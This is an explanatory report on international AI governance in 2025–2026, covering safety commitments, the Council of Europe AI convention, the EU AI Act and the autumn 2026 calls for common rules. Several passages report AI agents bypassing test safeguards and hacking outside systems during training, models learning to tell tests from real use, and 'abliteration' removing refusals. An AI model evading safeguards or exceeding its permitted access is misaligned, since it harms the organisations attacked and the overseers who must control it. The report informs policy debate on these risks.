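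*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) reports higher scores than the SaferAI study. It covers 16 companies that made safety pledges to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The six best all scored at least 66 percent and belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on meeting voluntary commitments. The two studies assess different pledges by different criteria, so their results do not contradict each other. They suggest that companies with an active interest in safety policy fulfil a fair part of what they promise, but the Seoul frameworks contain few precise promises.

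The frameworks have nonetheless acquired some legal force. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can show compliance by signing a code of practice that requires a framework. California requires large developers to publish one and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation, and vague wording makes that harder to determine. Legislators built on a voluntary promise, which is probably the best result of the Seoul commitments so far.

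### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at Bletchley also supported a review of the science of advanced AI, led by Bengio, and its reports have continued while the summit declarations have changed. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, and the first full edition in January 2025. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out on 3 February 2026, about two weeks before the New Delhi meeting. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations backed the process, though the United States did not back the second edition.

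The report covers general-purpose AI and divides its risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. The experts concluded that capabilities were still improving quickly, especially in mathematics, coding and autonomous work, though systems that solved very hard problems could still fail at simple ones. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI in cyberattacks.

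The experts judged that current systems did not yet have the abilities needed for the worst forms of loss of control, but were improving in relevant areas. Models had also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. Safeguards were getting better but still failed. The experts described the value of several layers of protection, each of which might catch what another missed, but recommended no particular policy.

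The incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face happened within six months of the safety report's publication. It supports the report's warning about autonomous systems and shows how quickly an annual assessment can become outdated. The UN's Scientific Panel now does similar work on a broader subject that includes AI's benefits. Bengio has a leading role in both, so agreement between their reports gives governments less independent confirmation than agreement between two unrelated groups would. The safety report's advantage is its narrower focus, which leaves more space for technical detail on severe risks.

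### The network of AI safety institutes

In Seoul, leaders of ten countries and the EU said they aimed to link their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and research their risks. The network started work in November 2024 with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China and India are not members.

The members began with joint tests. In the first, in 2024, British, American and Singaporean experts led an evaluation of one of Meta's Llama models on general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results. This matters because an international threshold would be of little use if laboratories in two countries disagreed on whether the same model had crossed it. A second exercise focused on languages. In July 2025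 the network reported on a third, in which members tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks.

In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from their name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain's own institute had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February 2025, and the American one had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The US standards agency NIST later removed "Safety Institute" from the name of its consortium with outside organisations and extended the group's work to AI adoption and innovation, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New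 Members* reported.

The new names reflect a change in politics, but they are a poor guide to the daily work. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes British testers who got a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax, by bombarding it with thousands of automated prompts. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. It has about 100 employees and £360 million of government money. Its American counterpart was to receive about $10 million in 2026. (The British figure is not an annual budget, so the gap is smaller than it looks, but it is still large.)

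Even the British institute needs companies' consent to test their models. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of its hacking abilities, but gave the institute access for safety tests. No other government organisation outside the United States got access. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement, which shows that a capable public body can work quickly. Other countries had to rely on what the British and Americans chose to share.

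Some governments are much further behind. India announced its own institute in January 2025 and advertised for a director in May 2026. *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times that October, complained that the institute was still not running and that no Indian body was dedicated to testing models for the country's users. Between the announcement and the article, India had hosted a summit of 90 countries. An institute is harder to set up than a summit declaration, which takes a host some months of diplomacy, because it needs specialists, computing power and the trust of companies.

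### The Hiroshima Process and OECD reporting

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, runs a parallel voluntary scheme. It started the Hiroshima AI Process under Japan's presidency in 2023, and two days before the Bletchley summit its leaders endorsed an 11-point code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code's measures include testing for risks before and after release, reporting incidents and protecting model weights. The leaders who met in Seoul supported the code.

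The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, added a reporting framework in February 2025. Companies answer a common set of questions about how they apply the code, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round. Common questions make companies easier to compare, but the companies describe their own conduct and nobody inspects it. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?*, written after the UN's Geneva Dialogue, lists the Hiroshima Process among many sets of guidance that have been produced faster than they are put into practice. It proposes to fix this with a stronger network of institutes that develop common methods and share what they learn.

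### The 2027 summit in Geneva

Switzerland will host the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, alongside the UN telecommunications agency's AI for Good meeting. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) lists two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity for all, and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The Swiss government also wants to establish stable processes for international dialogue, which could help because the summit series now starts afresh with each host.

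Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, is in charge of carrying out the plans. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* reports a cost of about 6 million Swiss francs and the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The summit will follow the UN's second Global Dialogue by about a month, so governments will have two chances to return to the thresholds they discussed in Seoul. By then there may also be early results from the Paris Call, a separate appeal of November 2026 in which governments and seven companies backed independent evaluations. The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028.

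## The Council of Europe's AI convention

While the summits produced voluntary declarations, the Council of Europe wrote the first binding treaty on AI. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The convention has not yet entered into force, but it is the best evidence so far of what governments will accept in a binding AI treaty.

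The Council made AI a priority in July 2019 and studied the case for a treaty until the end of 2021. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) uses interviews to reconstruct what followed. A negotiating committee started work in 2022, but the European Commission slowed it down until EU governments had agreed on instructions that November, and serious bargaining began only in spring 2023. Negotiators finished the text in March 2024, and ministers adopted it on 17 May. The process took nearly five years from the political decision to an agreed text, but only about one year was spent in serious negotiation. Eleven non-member states took part, including the United States, Canada and Japan, but China, India and Russia did not.

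### What a state promises

A state that joins must ensure that its public authorities follow seven principles when they use AI. The Council of Europe lists them as human dignity and individual autonomy, equality, privacy, transparency and oversight, accountability, reliability, and safe innovation. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to get enough information to challenge its decisions and must have an authority to complain to. They must also be told when they are dealing with an AI system.

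Article 16, on risk management, is the part of the convention closest to AI safety. Governments must ensure that risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law are assessed and reduced in advance, and again during a system's life where appropriate. They must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses of AI that are incompatible with those values, but each government decides for itself which uses those are.

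All of this is legally binding, yet many states could comply largely with laws they already have. In its explanatory report on the treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) says that no provision is intended to create new human rights. The treaty's recurring phrase "adopt or maintain" lets governments rely on existing measures, including administrative ones. Relying on existing law is sensible where AI creates new ways to break it, as when an algorithm discriminates against job applicants, but it helps less with dangers the law does not cover.

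### National security and private companies

The convention does not apply to national defence, which the Council's founding statute puts outside its remit. States also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. It still covers ordinary police work, and dual-use systems when they are used for purposes other than defence or national security. A security service must still respect the human rights treaties its country has joined, so the exemption removes only the convention's additional duties on AI.

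According to Hoxtell, the United States wanted the treaty to cover national security, partly because a government that disregards human rights would then have to accept limits on its security services to join. The European Commission could not agree because EU governments had insisted on keeping national security out of their own AI law and gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty. The United States eventually accepted the exemption.

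The two sides swapped roles on private companies. The Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies by default and let states opt out. The United States would accept binding rules only for public bodies and companies acting on their behalf. Congress was still debating how to regulate AI, and the administration could not promise more than existing law allowed. Britain, Canada and Japan supported the American position.

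The Americans mostly won. Every party must address the risks from private companies, but it can do so either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", which the Council of Europe says may be voluntary. A government could therefore argue that it meets this binding duty by encouraging a code like the one companies accepted in Seoul.

Each state must declare which option it has chosen. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records three declarations. Norway and the EU will apply the treaty's obligations to companies, which the EU will do through its AI Act. Ukraine will take other measures.

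### Follow-up without inspectors

Once the treaty is in force, a Conference of the Parties will oversee how states carry it out. The conference will meet only when a majority of the parties or the Council's Committee of Ministers requests it. It can recommend interpretations of the treaty and help settle disputes, but it cannot issue binding decisions. Each party must report on its own measures within two years of joining and periodically after that. The treaty does not give anyone the right to inspect a ministry, company or model on behalf of the other parties.

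Each state must instead have its own independent oversight bodies. This arrangement is common for human rights, where a violation usually has a victim who can complain or go to court. But a dangerous capability inside a laboratory harms no one until something goes wrong, so complaints are unlikely to reveal it in time.

The parties could strengthen the treaty later with a protocol, as states did with the ozone treaty. Ordinary amendments need the acceptance of every party.

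### A dangerous model before release

The convention would require very little of a company that tested an unreleased model and found it could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The company would have duties only if its government had ratified the treaty and turned the treaty's obligations into rules for companies.

Even a government that did both would be limited by the exemption for research and development. The treaty does not cover systems not yet made available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A model that stays on the company's servers would normally be exempt. The convention contains no capability threshold, a level of measured ability that would trigger extra duties. It does not require the company to tell a government about the result, protect the model's weights from theft or stop training. States are supposed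 to share information about risks that arise in research, but they may not know about results that companies have not disclosed.

The legal position changes once the company releases the model. The Council of Europe expects a released system to comply with the convention in principle, including in its design. Since a biological attack would threaten the right to life, a risk assessment under Article 16 should cover it. By then, however, the company has made the most important decision, and if it has published the weights, nobody can recall them. The treaty allows stronger protection, so a cautious government could require tests before release, but the treaty does not require it to.

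The gap exists partly because governments negotiated the treaty at the Council of Europe. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, stresses that the treaty has to be understood in that context. As a human rights organisation, the Council was well placed to write rules on automated welfare decisions but not on biological weapons.

### What the exemptions bought

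Critics think the negotiators conceded too much. Civil society groups such as AlgorithmWatch and Access Now warned during the talks that the treaty could become a declaration of principles with little binding force. A committee of PACE, the Council's parliamentary assembly, regretted that the draft did not cover public and private actors equally. The assembly also proposed limiting the national security exemption, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* concludes from the exemptions that future UN efforts may not produce a binding treaty at all.

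Companies' behaviour suggests the critics have a point. Hoxtell reports that private-sector attendance at the plenary meetings dropped considerably after the July 2023 draft came out. American companies expected no new rules from the treaty, and those in the EU would be subject to the AI Act anyway.

The negotiators respond that a demanding text would have attracted few countries. The Commission and many EU governments preferred a flexible treaty with wide participation to an ambitious one with little uptake outside Europe. They could accept this because the AI Act would protect people in the EU whatever the treaty said. Thomas Schneider, who chaired the negotiations, argued that the rules had to be binding but let states fit them to their own legal systems.

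The exemptions did bring in signatures. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories: 15 members of the Council of Europe, the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. But only the EU has ratified the convention. It did so on 15 May 2026 at a ministers' meeting in Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026), and news reports up to early December mention no other ratification.

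The treaty enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts towards the five, but the EU is not a member of the Council, so the treaty still needs four more, at least three of them from member states. Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and Britain are among the members that have signed the treaty and could ratify it.

Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) offers two explanations for the delay. One is the routine work of ratification, which can require a vote in parliament, legal checks and new domestic rules. The other is political. A government that has only signed can already present itself as a supporter, while the treaty's entry into force will lead the conference to start forming shared expectations about how governments should regulate AI. The lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the result "expressive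 hard law", which is binding in form but so far works mainly as a signal.

The AI convention has been open for signature for 27 months without entering into force, which is not yet unusual. The Council's convention on cybercrime, which also needed five ratifications, opened in November 2001 and entered into force 31 months later. In November 2025, Hoxtell expected the AI convention to get its five ratifications eventually, but thought it highly unlikely that the United States would ratify it under President Trump.

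So far, the exemptions have increased support for the convention without widening its obligations. They may have done little harm, since the EU would have had its stricter law anyway and the United States would not have signed a treaty that bound its companies. The main loss is in countries that would have accepted a stricter treaty, such as Norway, which chose to apply the obligations to companies although it was not required to.

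### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, binds companies directly. It applies in all 27 member states without ratification and covers any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Developers that ignore it can lose access to that market.

All developers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. They must also document their models and inform businesses that build on them, though some open-source models are exempt. The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones. As adopted in 2024, it presumes such a risk if training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) sets out the additional duties. Developers must evaluate the model, including by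 deliberately trying to make it fail or misbehave, and must assess and reduce its risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. Open-source models with systemic risk are exempt from neither the documentation duties nor the additional ones.

The Act applies in stages. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed some of them, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation* give the current dates:

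| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties and impose fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models placed on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit and policing (postponed) |
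| 2 August 2028 | Rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys (postponed) |

Lawmakers postponed the last two dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes more cosmetic than real and said that the EU had only gained time. That criticism concerns the rules for high-risk systems, which Raposo thinks are too demanding. The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for frontier models.

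The Commission can now evaluate models before release, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). It first used its investigatory powers on 29 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests for information. One went to developers, including some of the most advanced, and covered safety, security and independent testing. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. These requests do not establish that anyone broke the law, and it is too early to know how strictly the Commission will enforce it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates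 models had 36 staff in July. Britain's institute has about 100 but no comparable legal powers.

The company with the dangerous unreleased model would therefore face obligations if it wanted to sell that model in Europe. Many foreign developers want to sell there. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed the EU's code of practice, and Arab48 reports that Chinese companies also received requests for information. Because every company in the market has the same duties, none gains an advantage there by cutting back on safety.

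This leverage weakens if a model never reaches the European market. A developer can keep its most capable system for internal use or sell it elsewhere, and its own government can block foreign access. In June 2026 Washington cut off all foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models for two weeks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026). Like the convention, the Act also excludes military and national security uses. Few other governments could copy the approach alone, since a company can leave a small market at little cost.

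In November 2026 the European Parliament called for an international agreement on technologies with global security implications, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* reports that the resolution passed by 405 votes to 133. Europe already had the strictest AI law and was the only party to the first AI treaty, but most of its legislators evidently thought it needed an agreement with the countries that build AI.

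## The calls of autumn 2026 for common rules and a new institution

The European Parliament's resolution was one of many appeals for common AI rules in autumn 2026. Governments from several continents took part in three others. Norway and Finland launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September, France organised the Paris Call on 9 November, and the UN and Barbados held a summit in Bridgetown on 23 November. All three produced voluntary texts, and only the Call for Control proposes a new international institution.

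### Warnings from inside the industry

The appeals followed a summer in which AI systems bypassed test safeguards and entered real computer systems. OpenAI's agents were the best-known case. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Similar reports from three large developers made it harder to blame one careless company.

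On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned publicly that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, put the chance at more than 10 percent. There is no agreed method for making such estimates. Within days of Coxon's warning, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI all called for slower development of AI.

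A sceptic could point out that a general slowdown would also protect the companies already in the lead. The industry was divided on whether to slow down. The Brussels Times reported in *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* that the heads of Meta and Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, wanted to press ahead at full speed.

Guterres took the warnings seriously but rejected isolated, unverifiable pauses as a remedy. Xinhua reported him as saying on 16 September that if AI development ought to slow when the risks become too great, "we need more than good intentions". Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a laboratory has stopped training a model.

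A week later, Amodei told the UN Security Council that Anthropic "will slow down as much as necessary" to make each technology it releases safe, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). This promise illustrates the difficulty, because Anthropic decides how much is necessary. Amodei also said that managing these risks was bigger than any one company, which is close to Guterres's position.

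### The Call for Control

Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched their appeal as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) is less than a page long and contains one request for companies, one for governments and one for UN members.

The leaders want companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. Such access would be useful because outside experts mostly see the data that developers choose to share. It is less clear what would make the testing mandatory. The leaders addressed this request to companies, not legislators, so a company could argue that it complies by adopting its own testing rule, as companies did after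 Seoul.

The signatories want governments and regional organisations to adopt coordinated standards and shared reporting of serious safety incidents. They also want every region to have access to scientific expertise and to evaluations it can trust.

In their most ambitious request, the leaders ask UN members to start from the mechanisms they already have and to consider founding an international institution. It would set standards, "enable verification" and call governments together when a model crosses a capability threshold. Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, Anews reported.

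The comparison with the nuclear agency overstates what the text proposes. That agency has its own inspectors, whereas a body that only has to "enable" verification could publish methods and leave the checking to national institutes. It could call a meeting about a dangerous model, but the leaders did not propose giving it the power to stop such a model. The Swiss site cash.ch described a future body that sets binding standards and carries out checks, which goes beyond what the leaders signed. As the Hindustan Times (2026) pointed out, the Call does not establish an agency, specify thresholds or create a mandatory testing regime.

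It is still a significant step, because the UN's Advisory Body discussed an agency in 2024 and chose not to recommend one yet. Two years later, a sizeable group of governments wanted to examine the idea. Guterres welcomed the proposal the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

At launch, 22 leaders from 20 states and the European Commission had signed the Call. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. By late November, 32 states and the Commission supported the Call, according to figures from Gill that Head Topics reported.

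The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing from the Call at launch. Companies in the United States and China build most frontier models, and Britain has one of the best-equipped testing institutes.

The signatories cited executives' warnings about the pace of development but did not ask for a slowdown. More than 60 civil society organisations and experts have gone further and called for a worldwide halt, according to the title of the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

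### The case for enforcing existing law

AlgorithmWatch, the Berlin group that had criticised the Council of Europe's convention, objected to the Call on different grounds. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argued that politicians were losing control of the companies that make AI, not of the technology. A global agreement would take years to negotiate, and the companies could carry on in the meantime.

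Spielkamp wants the EU and the US government to enforce existing European legislation and laws against hacking now, and to make developers liable. He said the irresponsible behaviour would soon end if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

He is right about the time, since the Council of Europe needed nearly five years to agree on a convention that requires very little of companies. His criticism is also awkward for some signatories. Eight of the 20 states at launch belong to the EU, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen signed too. Since August, the Commission has had legal powers to evaluate models and restrict their sale, so she was asking companies for some things that her officials can already demand.

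But the heavy penalties are harder to obtain than Spielkamp suggests. The AI Act caps most fines on developers of frontier models at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, so a fine could reach €1 billion only if the company's turnover exceeded €33 billion. The Act does not provide for prison sentences. Laws against hacking usually require intent, and no human directed the individual steps when OpenAI's agents broke into other systems, so a prosecutor would have trouble showing that an executive intended the attack.

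Existing law also protects some countries much better than others. Enforcement in Brussels or Washington may improve a company's behaviour everywhere, but Kenya cannot decide when it happens or what it covers. Governments can enforce existing law while they negotiate common rules, since the Call does not prevent the Commission from fining a developer during negotiations. Spielkamp's objection is therefore strongest against governments that sign appeals but do not use the powers they already have.

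### The Paris Call

President Macron gathered about 50 participants on 9 November, many of them by video. The meeting continued talks that political leaders and AI executives had held at the G7 summit in Évian in June, according to ABC Color. This time companies signed the resulting text alongside governments, so it includes commitments from those who would have to carry them out.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) covers evaluation, responsibility and incident alerts. Its wording is firm on some points and very cautious on others.

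Governments, researchers and developers committed to a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They will focus on loss of control and on misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and to create a public collection of results and testing tools. The international network of AI safety institutes is supposed to help make results comparable, but its first joint test showed that this is difficult.

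The section on responsibility contains the companies' main promises:

- Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks.
- They will support evaluation by qualified independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices.
- They will build mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use.

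The reference to training and internal use matters most, because OpenAI's agents caused their damage during training and evaluations, and the Council of Europe's convention would normally exempt a model that a company has not released. The shutdown promise applies only to operations that a developer controls, so it does not cover copies that other people have downloaded. The developers acknowledged a related danger, "abliteration", in which users alter a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests, but they did not promise any particular measure against it.

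The signatories also committed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but a company in a country without such standards has nothing to comply with. Governments recognised that laws need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders, but they did not say who should pay.

The text is weakest on incident alerts. The signatories "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and sharing timely information about serious ones, and they will explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. None of this requires companies to report incidents by a deadline. Governments made the firmest promise in this area, committing to offer employees confidential channels for raising concerns without fear of retaliation.

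Published lists of the signatories differ. Canada's government named six states, ten companies and four civil society organisations, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). The Dutch government listed nine states, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, omitting Japan's Sakana AI. The French presidency's figure of seven companies covers those whose executives attended. By the Bridgetown summit two weeks later, Gill counted 17 states and ten developers, while Macron spoke of 18 leaders and 11 heads of AI companies.

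US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Only five of the 16 companies that made the original promises in Seoul had signed the Paris Call at launch: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Several of the new signatories, such as the video company Synthesia, are not known for the kind of model that most worries governments.

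Companies also committed to less in Paris than in Seoul, where they had promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a threshold. The Paris text contains neither thresholds nor that promise. According to Stanciuc, the French safety group CeSIA said that the text lacks teeth. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French presidency gave neither a timetable for carrying it out nor any sanctions.

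Macron later argued in a video message to the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to agree to the Paris principles to gain access to markets, dpa-AFX reported. Governments would need laws to impose such a condition, and the EU already has one in the AI Act. If several large markets imposed the condition together, Google and Meta would have a commercial reason to sign the principles.

### The Bridgetown summit and the Risk Management Framework

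The UN and Barbados wanted the discussion to extend beyond governments with AI companies. Gill told Goldberg that Barbados was a suitable host because the countries most exposed to global problems should help shape the solutions. The meeting on 23 November had more than 250 participants, according to UN information cited by the Berliner Zeitung. It did not cover military uses of AI, and the organisers had planned no negotiated outcome.

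In his speech, Guterres called on states to develop a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight", as quoted in Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. When he presented the hosts' joint appeal at the end of the day, he described it more modestly as a call to "begin discussions".

Guterres listed the framework's main elements for reporters. masquenoticiasblog's *Advierten que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* (2026) gives them as:

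- shared safety measures;
- common approaches to testing;
- clear safeguards and standards;
- basic transparency requirements;
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models;
- support to help every country apply them.

According to WAM (2026), he also wants countries to share lessons from serious incidents, use common terms and test AI systems under local conditions. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, a member of the Scientific Panel, told the summit that models perform much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles, so a safety test in English may reveal little about how a chatbot will behave in Bridgetown.

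Gill said before the meeting that the framework would give countries a structure for building their own AI safety systems, while leaving them free to make different choices. He said it would not be a treaty or regulation. He told Goldberg that it might include information about near misses as well as serious incidents, and guidance on the kind of testing capacity a country needs. For risks that remain after all precautions, he mentioned insurance schemes and plans to make societies more resilient.

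A framework of this kind can be useful without being binding. For instance, a financial regulator in a small country would not have to design its own test, because it could require a bank's AI supplier to provide results from a common one. A text that imposes no legal duties also needs no ratification, so a one-year deadline is conceivable. The "independent and credible oversight" is the difficult part, because evaluators would still need access to closed models and Guterres has not named a body to do the work.

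Gill sees three occasions in 2027 for governments to act on the ideas: the UN's second Global Dialogue in May, the Swiss summit in June and the G20 summit in Manchester in December. The G20 meeting comes after Guterres's deadline. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants AI to be a leading subject of Britain's G20 presidency. The United States and China are both G20 members, so an agreement there would carry more weight than another appeal from countries without frontier developers.

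### Mia Mottley's case for small states

Prime Minister Mottley of Barbados argued that small states often have no say in rules that affect them. According to the Berliner Zeitung, she said that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados, and that her government needs an off-switch. She wanted the switch to be a condition of purchase, so that a buyer can tell the supplier to stop.

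A government can write such a condition into its own contracts without waiting for an international agreement. A supplier might refuse a small customer, but several Caribbean governments buying together would be harder to refuse. The condition does not help the hacked bank, though, because Barbados may never have bought the system that attacked it.

For that case Mottley needs liability rules that work across borders. Barbados could pass a law that makes foreign developers pay, but it would still have to get a judgment enforced where the developers have their assets. The governments that signed the Paris Call accepted that laws should clarify responsibility for cross-border harm, but they referred only to "large-scale damages", and a theft that is serious for one Barbadian bank might not qualify.

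Mottley also said that the horse had already bolted and that only governments willing to legislate could rein in the concentration of power. Her call for legislation is in tension with a framework that is deliberately not regulation. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted part of her concern in a video message, saying that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety". But he added that AI needed to spread faster in the global South. Mottley's two demands would also help it spread there, since governments have more reason to buy a system if they can switch it off and claim compensation when it causes damage.

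### How the three appeals differ

| | Call for Control | Paris Call | Bridgetown appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters at launch | 20 states and the European Commission | Six to nine states and nine or ten companies, depending on the list | The UN Secretary-General and Barbados |
| Supporters by late November | 32 states and the Commission | 17 or 18 states and 10 or 11 companies | No published list |
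| Duties | Requests only | Companies promise disclosure and shutdown mechanisms; governments promise protection for whistleblowers | Request for talks on a framework |
| Deadline | None | None | One year, in Guterres's speech |
| Money | None | None | $3 billion target for the Global Fund, no named donors |
| Sanctions | None | None | None |

The Call for Control attracted the most governments and requires the least of them. The Paris Call sets clearer duties, mostly for companies, but fewer states support it. In principle, the Paris group could develop test methods, the UN framework could spread them, and the institution proposed in the Call for Control could keep them up to date. No one is yet responsible for coordinating these efforts, and the Paris signatories and the UN could easily end up with competing standards.

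### The Security Council

Two days after the launch of the Call for Control, the Security Council heard from Amodei, Altman and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face. Bengio told the meeting that the risks were real and near, and that no country could contain them alone, according to the Iranian newspaper Kayhan.

Amodei suggested that the Council start with narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also proposed evaluation systems that keep pace with the technology, and global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control. OpenAI wanted common measures of models' abilities and of companies' safeguards. Altman said that the important decisions belonged with accountable governments and that laboratories should not make them alone.

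Delangue, whose company had suffered the summer's best-known attack, drew a different lesson. He wanted better monitoring and disclosure of incidents, but he thought the biggest risk was the unequal distribution of powerful AI, between attackers and defenders and between a few companies and everyone else, so he defended open models and warned against decisions based on fear. "We were attacked by AI but, more importantly, we defended ourselves with AI," he said, according to dpa-AFX. Hugging Face's experience supports his point about defence, though attackers can download open models too.

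Council members disagreed about how to respond. Amodei's narrow ban probably has the best chance of avoiding a veto, since no permanent member openly defends biological weapons. But it would not address loss of control, the danger that had brought the executives to New York.

Latvia made AI a priority of its UN Security Council presidency in November. But its ambassador said the Council did not intend to set global rules for AI, which remained the General Assembly's task, as Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency* reported. The Council, whose decisions can bind every UN member, is therefore leaving the rules to the Assembly, which cannot make any state join a treaty.

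The Council's open debate on 24 November, the day after Bridgetown, was about technology and conflict. Guterres said that the states with the greatest AI capabilities bore the greatest responsibility, and he asked for direct communication channels to prevent miscalculation and escalation, according to Javan Online. ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026) reported that India was particularly worried about misuse by terrorists. Speakers broadly agreed that humans should oversee the technology and that it should comply with international law, according to SGGP's *Vietnam ready to join UN states in responsible use of emerging technologies* (2026). Latvia and Greece have created an informal expert group on emerging threats, which could keep the subject before the Council between debates.

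### Who will succeed Guterres

Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, almost eleven months before the deadline he proposed in Bridgetown. He said he would advise his successor to pay particular attention to controlling AI, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. There was still no successor in early December.

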